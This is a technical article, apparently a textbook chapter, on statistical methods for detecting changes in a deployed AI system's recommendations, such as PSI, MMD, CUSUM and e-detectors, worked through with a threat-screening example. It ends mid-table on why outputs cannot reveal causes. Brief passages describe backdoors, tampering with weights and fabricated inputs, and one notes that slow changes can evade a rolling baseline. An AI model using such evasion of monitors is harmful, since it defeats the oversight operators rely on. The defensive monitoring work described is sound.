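# Detecting unusual patterns in an AI system's own recommendations

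## What it means to monitor an AI system's outputs

Output monitoring means tracking the recommendations an AI system makes in service and raising an alarm when their overall pattern departs from normal. Hospitals use AI systems to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, banks to flag card payments that may be fraudulent, and armed forces to flag possible threats. The operators of any such system can count its recommendations, plot them and compare them with those from earlier weeks. An output monitor is the procedure that compares the recommendations with a baseline and raises the alarm. The baseline is the record of outputs from a period when the operators believe the system worked properly.

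Suppose a system screens 1,000 incoming reports a day and recommends that analysts escalate about 2% of them, or about 140 a week. One week it recommends escalating 4%, or about 280. The analysts can't tell from the count alone whether the threat has grown, a data feed has broken, a supplier has installed a new version of the model, or an intruder has tampered with it.

### What a monitor can record

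The escalation rate is the easiest measure to record, but it leaves out a lot of information. Most recommendations are based on a score. For example, the model might give each report a number between 0 and 1, and the software escalates any report that scores above 0.9. If ordinary reports that used to score 0.3 begin to score 0.6, the escalation rate stays at 2% because none of them crosses the cut-off, even though the scores have changed. Some models also output a confidence, an estimate of how likely their answer is to be right, and the share of low-confidence answers can grow before any rate changes.

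With language models, the record also includes text, and with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, it includes sequences of actions. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, lists both among the usable signals: the full text of requests and responses, and "execution traces", which log each step and each tool call. The traces can reveal an unsafe action or a string of invalid tool calls even when the agent's final answer is correct. It is also worth recording how staff respond to the recommendations, since *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists frequent overrides, along with excessive alerts, among the practical warning signs.

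A total can hide where a change occurred. If one sensor supplies 100 of the 1,000 daily reports and its escalation rate jumps from 2% to 22%, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 4%, while the rate for the other 900 reports stays at 2%. Opposite changes can also cancel out, as when one region's daily escalations fall from 10 to 0 and another's rise from 10 to 20, leaving the total at 20. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of monitoring research, notes that failures often occur in small subsets of the inputs, where overall figures miss them.

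### Outputs, inputs and accuracy

Operators can also monitor the system's inputs or measure how often it is right. An input monitor for the report-screening system would track things like the length of reports, their origin and the share with missing fields. These statistics can reveal a broken feed early, but they contain no information about the model and would stay the same if someone replaced it.

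People care about accuracy, but measuring it requires the correct answer for each case, which machine-learning researchers call a label. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, orders its monitoring by time. Data checks run before any outcomes are available, forecast checks look for implausible values and abrupt changes, and performance checks begin only after the real sales figures have settled. An error rate calculated earlier, from incomplete sales records, can be misleadingly low.

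Output monitoring needs no labels and responds to changes in both the inputs and the model, but a change in the pattern of outputs doesn't prove that the system is making more mistakes. Naveed and colleagues make this point about "prediction drift", their term for a shift in the distribution of a model's outputs, and *Phorecaster365* treats all indicators of this kind as "investigation signals". For example, if real threats have doubled, a rise in the escalation rate from 2% to 4% may be correct, and a system that still escalated 2% of cases would be faulty.

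In some fields, waiting for labels is practical because they arrive soon enough to be useful. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports delays from a real fraud-detection system. The bank blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, but it had blocked a large majority within a week to ten days. Those figures can only include frauds that somebody eventually noticed. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the gap between a decision and its label the "blind period" and says it lasts from days to months in fraud detection, credit scoring and clinical risk assessment.

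*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how delayed labels can hold up the detection of a classifier's decline. In its simulation, the classifier's precision, the share of flagged cases that really are positive, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and an alarm was set to go off after a drop of more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm went off shortly after the decline began. A week's delay in the labels pushed the alarm back by several simulation steps of about 1.7 days each. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm never went off before the simulation ended. A longer run would presumably have caught the decline, but long after the decisions it affected.

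Sometimes a system's own recommendation prevents anyone from learning the correct answer. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses TREWS, a hospital system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Its alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and more often. When a flagged patient gets antibiotics and stays well, the record cannot show whether the alert was false or the treatment worked. The report-screening system has a similar problem with the cases it doesn't flag. If analysts open only the 20 escalated reports, a threat that the system missed among the other 980 may never get a label.

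### One odd recommendation and a changed pattern

Leest and colleagues distinguish methods that flag individual cases far outside the training data from methods that flag changed batches. A reviewer can deal with an individual case by reading it. For example, if the system escalates a routine supply report, an analyst can see that this makes no sense and reject the escalation. Reviewers can't find a changed pattern this way, because each of the 280 escalated reports might look reasonable to escalate even though the total is unusual.

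A monitor that tracks rates is the wrong tool for catching a single disastrous false alarm, which adds only one case to the week's count and barely changes the rate. Generative systems can also respond differently to identical inputs, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, so one odd answer from such a system is weak evidence of a change.

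### Where a changed pattern can come from

Leest and colleagues give an example from online retail. A shop uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and an alert shows that page visits by younger users have suddenly dropped. Three different causes could produce this same alert. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which is harmless. A competitor's flash sale may have changed how younger users behave, which would require retraining the model. Or someone may have changed a database format without telling anyone, so that the model is receiving corrupted data, which calls for a repair rather than retraining.

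It helps to distinguish four sources of change in the report-screening system's recommendations. One is an environment change, a real change in the world that the system observes. For example, if an adversary becomes more active, more of the 1,000 reports describe something dangerous, and the system correctly escalates more of them.

A pipeline fault is an error introduced into data on the way to the model or from the model to the user, while the world and the model stay the same. For example, a feed might start to deliver distances in miles when the model expects kilometres, so that everything looks closer than it is. Faults can also occur after the model produces its output. If a message queue starts to deliver every escalation twice, 20 a day becomes 40, even though the model's output hasn't changed. Such faults are common. According to slides from a 2021 USENIX conference on keeping large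 computer systems running, what goes wrong in production machine learning is usually not specific to machine learning. The examples listed include badly checked rollouts, overload and unexpected interactions between systems.

A model change is any alteration of the model or its instructions. A supplier ships an update, or an engineer edits the prompt that tells a language model what to escalate, or somebody lowers the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.85 and forgets to mention it. (One could argue about whether the cut-off is part of the model. It decides what the model's scores turn into, so it belongs here.)

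A compromise is a change someone makes to get the system to give wrong recommendations. An attacker can change the model by tampering with its weights (the learned numbers that determine its answers) or by planting a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger). An attacker can also change the data without touching the model. Twenty convincing but fabricated reports a day would be enough to raise the escalation rate from 2% to 4%, with the model and the pipeline both working as designed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes falsified patient records among its examples of shifting data in hospitals. The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, lists maliciously modified data and data drift as separate risks in guidance it issued jointly with other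 agencies. Only the first is malicious, but both can produce the same numbers, and an attacker has every reason to make modified data look like drift.

### Fixed weights and a moving world

Drift is a growing mismatch between a model and the conditions it works in. A model with fixed weights computes the same function over time. Many language models pick their words partly at random, but the probabilities behind the choice stay the same if the weights, settings and input do. A system that retrains itself on new data does change, and each retraining counts as a model change even if it happens on schedule.

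A little notation makes this exact. Let x stand for a report, let p(x) be the share of all incoming reports that look like x, and let f(x) equal 1 if the model recommends escalating x and 0 if it does not. Then

escalation rate = the sum of f(x) · p(x) over all possible reports x.

The right-hand side of the formula contains only the mix of reports p(x) and the function f, not the correct answer for each report. Apart from chance and faults behind the model, the rate can therefore go from 2% to 4% only if p(x) or f has changed.

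Statisticians classify changes in the data by which probabilities change and which stay the same. If y is the correct answer for a report that looks like x, then p(y|x) is the probability that the report describes a real threat.

- **Covariate shift**: the mix of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shoppers whose buying habits change with the season while the fraudsters' strategies do not.
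- **Label shift**: the share of each correct answer p(y) changes, while cases with a given answer look as they always did, so p(x|y) stays the same. Dolin and colleagues use winter flu: more patients have it, and a flu patient looks the same as in summer.
- **Concept drift**: the relation p(y|x) itself changes. New clinical guidelines change how doctors treat a set of symptoms, and the same symptoms now lead to different outcomes.

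Label shift also changes p(y|x), as the table of shifts in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows. A fever in January is more likely to be flu than the same fever in July, so a model that learned its probabilities in summer will understate the risk in winter, although flu itself has not changed.

Papers use these terms differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, which includes all three. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls any change in p(x) covariate drift and adds the word "pure" only when p(y|x) stays fixed. Real cases can also fit more than one category. Dolin and colleagues classify a new laboratory assay for troponin, a protein that doctors measure to detect heart damage, as covariate shift. But if the new assay's numbers are not comparable with the old ones, the same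 reading means something different for the patient, so p(y|x) has changed too.

Concept drift in the narrow sense, where p(y|x) changes while p(x) and the model stay the same, does not change the escalation rate that an output monitor tracks. The system still recommends 2% of cases for escalation, but increasingly the wrong ones. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial drift. His combined label-free indicators caught every case of covariate shift but missed concept drift whenever the input distribution stayed the same, as theory predicts. Monitoring for concept drift is rare in practice; Naveed and colleagues found only two sources out of 94 that do it.

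### Two questions

Solozobov credits Lu and colleagues with dividing research on drift into whether it has occurred, what has changed, and how to respond. The response depends on what the organisation does with the recommendations. The first two questions need different evidence, so it helps to ask which of them a piece of evidence bears on. An analyst needs the stream, a baseline and some statistics to find out whether the move from 2% to 4% is more than chance. Finding out why it happened takes other information, such as error logs, a record of software releases, or news of what the adversary is doing. Naveed and colleagues found the same split in practice, where tools largely automate the detection of problems and people still do much of the investigating. They also found that of 78 sources presenting a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine had evaluated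 it in live production.

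## Statistical theory: how a change in the outputs is detected

An analyst can test whether a rise from 2% to 4% is more than chance by comparing two batches of outputs, or by keeping a running score that is updated with each case. Comparing batches is simpler and works well for a one-off question. A running score suits a system that operates for years, because it controls how often false alarms occur over the whole period.

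### Comparing two windows

The report-screening system escalated 140 of 7,000 reports in a baseline week and 280 of 7,000 this week. If the true rate had been the same in both weeks, the best estimate of it would be the pooled figure, 420 out of 14,000 or 3%, and each week should have produced about 210 escalations and 6,790 other reports. The chi-square test measures how far the actual counts lie from these expected ones. For each of the four counts, the analyst squares the difference, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

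70²/210 + 70²/210 + 70²/6,790 + 70²/6,790 ≈ 48.1

When nothing has changed, this sum exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of comparisons and reaches 48 in fewer than one in a billion, so chance is not a plausible explanation here.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the model's scores instead of the counts. For every possible score, the analyst computes the share of reports at or below it in each week, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. With 7,000 reports in each window, a gap above roughly 0.023 is significant at the 5% level. The test is good at finding changes in the middle of the distribution but poor at finding them in the tails. If all the extra escalations come from reports that used to score just under the 0.9 cut-off, and no other scores move, the largest gap is 0.02, which is not significant, although the chi-square test on the same two weeks gave a statistic of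 48. For shifts in rare events, Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test, which is more sensitive to the tails.

Banks mostly use a third measure, the population stability index or PSI. The analyst divides the scores into bands and computes

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − baseline share) × ln(new share / baseline share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Here is an example in which middling scores have become more common while the escalation rate has stayed at 2%.

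| Score band | Baseline share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 50% | 35% | 0.053 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 18% | 33% | 0.091 |
| above 0.9 | 2% | 2% | 0 |

The total is 0.144. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 is investigated, and anything higher is treated as a material change. This shift would therefore be investigated, which seems right. But if the analyst uses only two bands, escalated and not escalated, the doubling from 2% to 4% gives a PSI of 0.014, which counts as no change. The escalation rate would have to reach about 8.6% for the PSI to reach 0.10.

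Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the index and its cut-offs to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis, who did not connect them to sample size or to a defined amount of change. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use the cut-offs without reference to error rates. The cut-offs also vary between sources. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper one at 0.2.

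Chance alone can produce a high PSI when the sample is small. When nothing has changed, the number of cases times the PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution whose average is the number of bands minus one. With 50 cases in ten bands, the average PSI is therefore about 9/50, or 0.18. Potgieter and colleagues simulated this situation a million times and found a PSI of 0.25 or more in 24% of samples, high enough for a bank to be advised to rebuild a model that had nothing wrong with it. With 500 cases, this almost never happened.

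Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a real shift whose true PSI was 0.1. The estimate exceeded the 0.25 cut-off in 55% of samples of 50 cases, but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. They count this as a failure to detect change, though the result seems partly built into the set-up, since a larger sample brings the estimate closer to 0.1, which is below the cut-off. The doubled escalation rate is a better example of the failure. With 7,000 reports, the number of cases times the PSI is about 100, well above the significance threshold of 3.84, but the customary rule would still ignore the change.

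Another practical weakness of the index is that it becomes infinite when a band is empty in one period and occupied in the other, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes. But it needs only the share of cases in each band. This is useful in medicine, where data on whole populations often come only in aggregated form, as Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*.

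Replacing the fixed cut-offs with a significance test creates the opposite problem. A bank that screens a million payments a week would find a rise in its escalation rate from 2.00% to 2.05% significant, even though the change is too small for anyone to want to act on. Potgieter and colleagues propose that users first state how far any band's share may move, say by five percentage points, and then test whether the change exceeds that tolerance. Their method requires a tolerance no larger than the smallest baseline share, so with a 2% escalation rate it can be at most two points.

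### Comparing text

A language model's answers don't fall into bands. To compare two weeks of written summaries, an analyst can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, then compares the two collections of lists. It needs a kernel, a function that gives a similarity for any pair. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a common one that equals 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and sets the scale of that fall from the median distance between pairs. The squared statistic is

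MMD² = average similarity within the new window + average similarity within the baseline − 2 × average similarity between the two

If all three average similarities are 0.60, the statistic is 0. If the new summaries are as similar to one another as before but their average similarity to the old ones drops to 0.50, the statistic is 0.20. To test whether 0.20 could be due to chance, the analyst mixes the texts from both windows, splits them at random many times and recomputes the statistic for each split, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) describes. If 3 of 1,000 random splits give a value as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.3%.

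A kernel is called characteristic if the true MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical (*Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* (2026) gives the definition). Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare sentence embeddings, is not characteristic. It reacts only to a change in the average embedding, so if half the summaries became more alarming and half more reassuring, the two changes could cancel out. *Consistent Kernel Change-Point Detection under m-Dependence for Text Segmentation* (2025) tests it anyway because practitioners use it. *Laplacian U-Processes for Multiple Change-Point Detection in Dependent Text Networks* (2026) points out that MMD can detect only differences that the embedding captures, and that the resulting number doesn't show which feature of the language changed. After an MMD alarm, an analyst still has to read the texts to find out what changed.

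Nearest-neighbour tests, such as the one in *ASK-NN* (2026), are one alternative to MMD. They pool the two windows and check how often a text's closest neighbours come from its own window. With any of these tests, comparing whole windows can reveal changes that no single text would. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies this idea to the queries that users send to a language model, where someone trying to copy the model may send thousands of questions that each look ordinary.

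Dolin and colleagues warn that when the data have many dimensions, these tests need more samples and can become less likely to detect a real change. Every test in their table of candidates, from the simple comparison of averages to MMD, also assumes that the cases within each window are independent and come from one distribution.

### What happens when the test runs every day

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of the comparisons where nothing has changed. That rate may be tolerable for a single test, but a daily test would give about 18 false alarms a year on average. If the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% within two weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁴) and 79% within 30 days. The false-alarm interval, the average number of cases between alarms when nothing has changed, is 20 days here, or 20,000 reports.

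A stricter test, at a level of 0.1%, would raise a false alarm every 1,000 days on average, or once per million reports, but each day's test would miss more real changes. The same problem arises within a single task in *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), which scores an AI agent's work after every step to find out early whether it will fail. Repeated checking makes false alarms more likely, particularly because nobody knows in advance how many steps the agent will take.

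### Shewhart charts and CUSUM

Sequential methods are designed around the average time between false alarms. The oldest is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for industrial quality control and described in a 1931 book. Its user plots each day's result and raises an alarm when a point crosses a fixed limit, often three standard deviations from the average. With 1,000 independent reports a day and a 2% escalation rate, the average is 20 escalations a day and the standard deviation is 4.4. The upper limit is therefore just over 33, so it takes 34 escalations to raise the alarm. If nothing has changed, this happens about once every 410 days. If the rate doubles, the chart has about an 85% chance of raising the alarm on the first day.

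The chart is much worse at detecting small changes. To get a false-alarm interval of at least one million reports, the operators have to raise the limit to 36 escalations. If the rate then rises from 2% to 2.2%, the chart takes almost 300 days on average to raise an alarm, because it uses only the current day's count. In their survey of the field, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) call this "information loss". They also cite proofs that no other method has a better chance of raising the alarm at the moment of a change. The chart also works for text. In one version, the user compares the latest block of outputs with several blocks of baseline data by MMD and plots the average result.

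In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up evidence from past cases. To set one up, the operators choose the baseline rate and a changed rate they would like to detect, for instance 2% and 4%. Each new case then gets a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable that case is under the changed rate than under the baseline:

- for an escalated report, ln(0.04/0.02) = +0.693
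- for any other report, ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206

The running score W starts at zero, and after each case the monitor computes

new W = the larger of 0 and (old W + the log-likelihood ratio of the new case)

and raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold b. It takes about 34 ordinary reports to cancel one escalation. At the baseline rate, escalations come only once in 50 reports, so W tends to fall and keeps returning to zero. At 4% they come once in 25, and W climbs by about 7.9 per thousand reports. The floor at zero is important. Without it, a long quiet period would build up a large negative score, which a real change would first have to work off.

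In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed comparing change-detection methods that have at least a given interval between false alarms by their worst-case average detection delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of his work, describes this formulation in detail. Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal by this measure in the limit of very long intervals, and George Moustakides showed in 1986 that a slightly modified form is optimal at every interval. The proofs assume that cases are independent and that the operators know the distribution of outputs before and after the change.

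In practice, operators rarely know the changed distribution. The CUSUM above rises on average only when the escalation rate exceeds about 2.9%. After a permanent increase to 2.5%, the score would tend to fall, and only a chance cluster of escalations would trigger the alarm. It also doesn't react to a fall in the rate, so operators who worry about missed threats need a second CUSUM to detect one. Xie and colleagues describe two ways to cover a range of possible changes. The generalized likelihood ratio uses whichever changed rate fits the data best, and the mixture method averages over many rates. Both usually need more computing, because the user can't update them from the last score alone. A simpler option is the exponentially weighted moving average, which gradually gives older cases less weight and doesn't require operators to specify the changed distribution.

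### How quickly an alarm can come

A simple formula gives the approximate detection delay of the best possible method:

detection delay ≈ ln(false-alarm interval) / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per case after the change. It measures how much evidence a typical case contributes. For a rise from 2% to 4%,

D = 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.02) + 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ 0.00793

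*A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) traces the result to Lorden, and CUSUM illustrates the reasoning. A threshold of b = ln(false-alarm interval) is high enough to keep false alarms as rare as required, and after a change the score rises towards the threshold by D per case.

For a false-alarm interval of one million cases, the logarithm is 13.8. Dividing it by 0.00793 gives a delay of about 1,740 cases, less than two days of reports. For a rise from 2% to 2.2%, D is only 0.0000989 and the delay is about 140,000 cases, or 140 days. A change one tenth the size takes 80 times as long to detect. Lengthening the false-alarm interval adds much less delay. Going from one million cases to ten million adds a sixth, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the interval.

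These two delays are rough, and the second is very rough. The theorem, which Xie and colleagues state as a lower bound, describes what happens as the false-alarm interval grows without limit, and one million is not a large number when each case contributes so little evidence. Better estimates for a tuned CUSUM come from Wald's approximations, which ignore the small amount by which the score overshoots the threshold:

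false-alarm interval ≈ (eᵇ − b − 1) / D₀  
detection delay ≈ (b − 1 + e⁻ᵇ) / D

D₀ is the divergence in the other direction, from the changed rate to the baseline. It is 0.00634 for the larger rise and 0.0000958 for the smaller one.

| Rise in the escalation rate | Delay by the simple formula | Delay by Wald's approximations | Threshold b for the second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 1,740 cases | about 1,000 cases | 8.8 |
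| 2% to 2.2% | 140,000 cases | about 37,000 cases | 4.6 |

So a well-tuned monitor could detect the small rise in about 37,000 cases, roughly a quarter of the 140,000. The Shewhart chart needs about 295,000, though its false-alarm interval is somewhat longer, at about 1.4 million cases compared with one million for the monitor. An operator who set the monitor's threshold at 13.8 to be safe would lengthen its false-alarm interval to around ten billion cases, but would take longer to detect the rise.

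All these figures assume that the change is sudden and permanent, and that the operators know the baseline rate exactly. A 2% rate estimated from one week of 7,000 reports has a standard error of 0.17 percentage points, almost as large as the rise from 2% to 2.2%. If the true rate had been 2.2% all along and the baseline week happened to show 2%, the monitor would raise an alarm even though nothing had changed. To reduce the standard error to 0.02 points, the operators would need about 490,000 baseline cases, or 16 months of reports. For small changes, having too few baseline cases may be a bigger problem than the choice of method.

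### E-processes and e-detectors

Newer methods make weaker assumptions, and they are easiest to understand as bets. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the escalation rate has risen above 2%. Each escalated report doubles her money, and each report that isn't escalated multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If the chance of an escalation is exactly 2%, the game is fair, because 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1. If the chance is lower, she loses money on average. So if she ends up with much more than she started with, that is evidence that the rate has risen.

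Statisticians call the gambler's money in such a fair game a test martingale. An e-process is slightly more general. It is never negative, and as long as nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when someone stops to look. In that case, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. For example, if the rate stays at 2%, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever turning one unit into 100. Operators can therefore check an e-process after every case without increasing the number of false alarms, which they can't do with an ordinary test.

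A single bet is a poor monitor, though, because it starts on the first day. At the baseline rate the gambler typically loses more than 99% of her money over a thousand reports, and she would have to win all of it back after a change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet with every case. If L is the factor by which the latest case multiplies the money, the total M of all the bets is

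new M = L × (old M + 1)

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion, which dates from the 1960s. Using the most successful single bet instead of the total gives the CUSUM form. An e-detector is any such score whose expected value, when nothing has changed, is at most the number of cases so far. Raising the alarm when M reaches one million guarantees that false alarms are, on average, at least one million cases apart. This is because M is at least one million when the alarm goes off, and its average can't exceed the average number of cases seen by then.

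The guarantee holds for a record of any length, even if the cases are not independent or don't follow the same distribution. In the example, it requires only that the chance of an escalation, given everything that came before, never exceeds 2%. The operators also don't need to know the shape of the distribution. Shin and colleagues applied the method to the points difference in each game of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, assuming only that the difference never exceeded 80. With a false-alarm interval of at least 1,000 games, the method raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. An AI model's scores often lie between 0 and 1, so the same approach could track their average.

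A threshold of one million has to work for every distribution that the operators allow, so it can be higher than the actual distribution requires and delay the alarm. Shin and colleagues say this threshold may be "very conservative" for the CUSUM form and recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form when the baseline varies.

*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors also limit early false alarms, which a long average time to a false alarm doesn't guarantee. A monitor could raise a false alarm on the first day in half of all deployments, run for two million cases before one in the other half, and still average about one million cases. With an e-detector and a threshold of one million, the chance of a false alarm within the first t cases is at most t divided by one million, which is no more than 3% in the first 30 days. Operators could also require a small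 chance of any false alarm however long the system runs, but then, as Shin and colleagues note, the detection delay typically grows with the time the system has already been in service.

Sadhuka and colleagues use this kind of guarantee for agents, where it makes sense because a task ends. Their score is a ratio of probabilities learned from data, so Ville's inequality doesn't strictly apply, and they set the threshold from a calibration set of successful runs. They would need at least 59 such runs to be 95% sure that the monitor flags no more than 5% of successful runs.

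### Conformal test martingales

Conformal test martingales don't need a stated baseline rate. For each new case, the monitor computes how strange it is and ranks it among all the cases so far. Suppose the monitor uses the model's own score for this, and a new report scores 0.97. If nine of the 999 earlier reports scored at least as high, the new one is among the ten strangest of 1,000, and its p-value is 0.01. If the order of the cases carries no information, which statisticians call exchangeability, these p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 (with ties broken at random). The gambler bets that small p-values will come up more often than an even spread would produce. She might multiply her money by 2 × (1 − p) each time, which is a fair game when the p-values are evenly spread. A p-value of 0.01 then almost doubles her money, while one of 0.9 leaves her with a fifth of it.

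Shin and colleagues show that these bets can be used in an e-detector, with the same guarantee on the false-alarm interval. They add that choosing the measure of strangeness "may be tricky". For example, a monitor that measured only the length of the reports would not detect a change in their scores.

Ranking each case among all earlier ones also has a drawback. After a change, the new cases join the comparison group and soon no longer look strange. The gambler therefore has to win enough soon after the change, before the p-values become evenly distributed again and she loses her advantage.

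### Seasons and repeated reports

Exchangeability fails whenever the escalation rate depends on the day of the week. If the system escalates 2.2% of reports on weekdays and 1.5% at weekends, the average is still 2%, but the order of the cases carries information. A conformal monitor could correctly detect this pattern and raise an unnecessary alarm. A CUSUM with a fixed 2% baseline would tend to drift towards its alarm threshold on weekdays, at least if it were tuned to small changes.

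The usual remedy is to compare each period with earlier periods of the same kind, such as Mondays with earlier Mondays and January with earlier Januaries. Xie and colleagues give a general version of CUSUM that uses each case's probability given everything before it, so the expected rate can vary with the day or season. This requires a record that covers the season, and a hospital that installed its system in March has no baseline for winter flu. Alternatively, the operators can allow the baseline to be anything up to, say, 2.5% and set an e-detector to look for rates above that, but they will then miss rises that stay below the limit.

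Repeated reports of the same event greatly shorten the false-alarm interval. Suppose the 1,000 daily reports come from 200 events, with five near-identical reports each, and the system escalates all five or none. The average is still 20 escalations a day, but seven escalated events are now enough to cross the Shewhart limit of 34. This happens on 11% of days even when nothing has changed, so the false-alarm interval falls from about 410 days to nine.

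E-detectors don't assume independence, but they don't solve this automatically. Once the system has escalated the first report of an event, the chance that it escalates the next report of it is 100%, far above the 2% the guarantee depends on. The operators would have to count events instead of reports, or model the dependence. *Consistent Kernel Change-Point Detection under m-Dependence for Text Segmentation* studies text sequences in which only items within a fixed distance of one another are related.

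### Many subgroups at once

Monitoring each subgroup separately can catch changes that don't show in the total, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose ten sensors each supply 100 reports a day. If each sensor's monitor gives a false alarm every 1,000 days on average, the operators will get one about every 100 days. To reduce that to one every 1,000 days, each monitor must average 10,000 days between false alarms, which is one million of that sensor's reports.

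Separate monitors detect some changes faster than a monitor of the total, and others more slowly. For the single sensor whose jump to 22% lifts the overall rate to 4%, the simple formula gives a delay of about 40 of that sensor's reports, or less than half a day, while a monitor of the total needs 1,740 reports, or 1.7 days. But if the rate doubles at all ten sensors, each separate monitor needs about 1,740 reports from its own sensor, which take 17 days to collect. The first of the ten would probably go off somewhat earlier. It therefore makes sense to monitor the total as well as the parts. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) surveys methods for monitoring many streams at once.

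With hundreds of subgroups and several measures for each, preventing almost every false alarm makes the monitors slow. Dolin and colleagues suggest instead controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. One method they name, e-BH, uses the gamblers' winnings described above. With ten monitors and a tolerated share of 10%, one monitor needs winnings of 100 to raise an alarm alone, but two can raise alarms together if each has reached 50. The method remains valid even if the monitors depend on one another, which is useful when several sensors observe the same events.

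### A baseline that absorbs the change

A baseline has to be updated sometimes, because the world changes and a comparison with data from three years ago would produce constant alarms. But if each week is compared only with the one before, a rate can double without any week looking unusual. Suppose the escalation rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a day, so that it doubles in 200 days. From one week to the next it rises by 0.07 points, while chance alone produces differences of about 0.24 points between two weeks of 7,000 reports. A weekly test at the 5% level then has about a 6% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 5% if the rate were not changing.

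The same creep is easy to detect against a frozen baseline week. After ten weeks the rate is 2.7%, which differs from the baseline by nearly three standard deviations. If the baseline instead follows recent data, an intruder who knows this can avoid detection by making changes slowly. Resetting the baseline after every model update carries a similar risk, because the new baseline includes any other change that happens at the same time.

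Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, compare a model's error rate in service with a fixed baseline. They measure the error rate once under normal conditions and compute an upper bound on it. They then compute a lower bound on the average error rate in service, and raise an alarm when it exceeds the upper bound by more than a stated tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however often operators check. Because the baseline is fixed, a slow decline in performance can't shift it, and a harmless shift in the data isn't counted as a decline. The method needs some correct labels in every period, although output monitoring was meant to work without them.

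It can also be slow to detect a change late in a system's life, because it averages the error rate over the whole time in service. If a model works normally for 300 days and its error rate then jumps by twice the tolerance, the average doesn't exceed the tolerance until another 300 days have passed. A shorter averaging period would react sooner, but it would bring back the false alarms that come from testing many separate periods.

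## Statistical theory: why the outputs alone do not reveal the cause

Often no further analysis of the outputs can show what caused an alarm, because quite different causes can produce exactly the same outputs.

### One number, three unknowns

The escalation rate is the model's response averaged over the mix of incoming reports. Splitting the reports into real threats and everything else gives

escalation rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

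where π is the share of reports that describe a real threat, the sensitivity is the share of real threats that the system escalates, and the false-positive rate is the share of other reports that it escalates. Epidemiologists use the same equation for imperfect medical tests. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that it has three unknowns, while a survey supplies only one number, the share of positive tests.

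Suppose that 1% of reports describe real threats, the sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is 1.1%. The escalation rate is then about 2%. It can double because there are more threats or because there are more false alarms:

| Per 1,000 reports | Baseline | More threats | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 10 | 33 | 10 |
| False-positive rate | 1.1% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Real threats escalated | 9 | 29 | 9 |
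| False alarms | 11 | 11 | 31 |
| Total escalated | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Precision | 45% | 73% | 22% |

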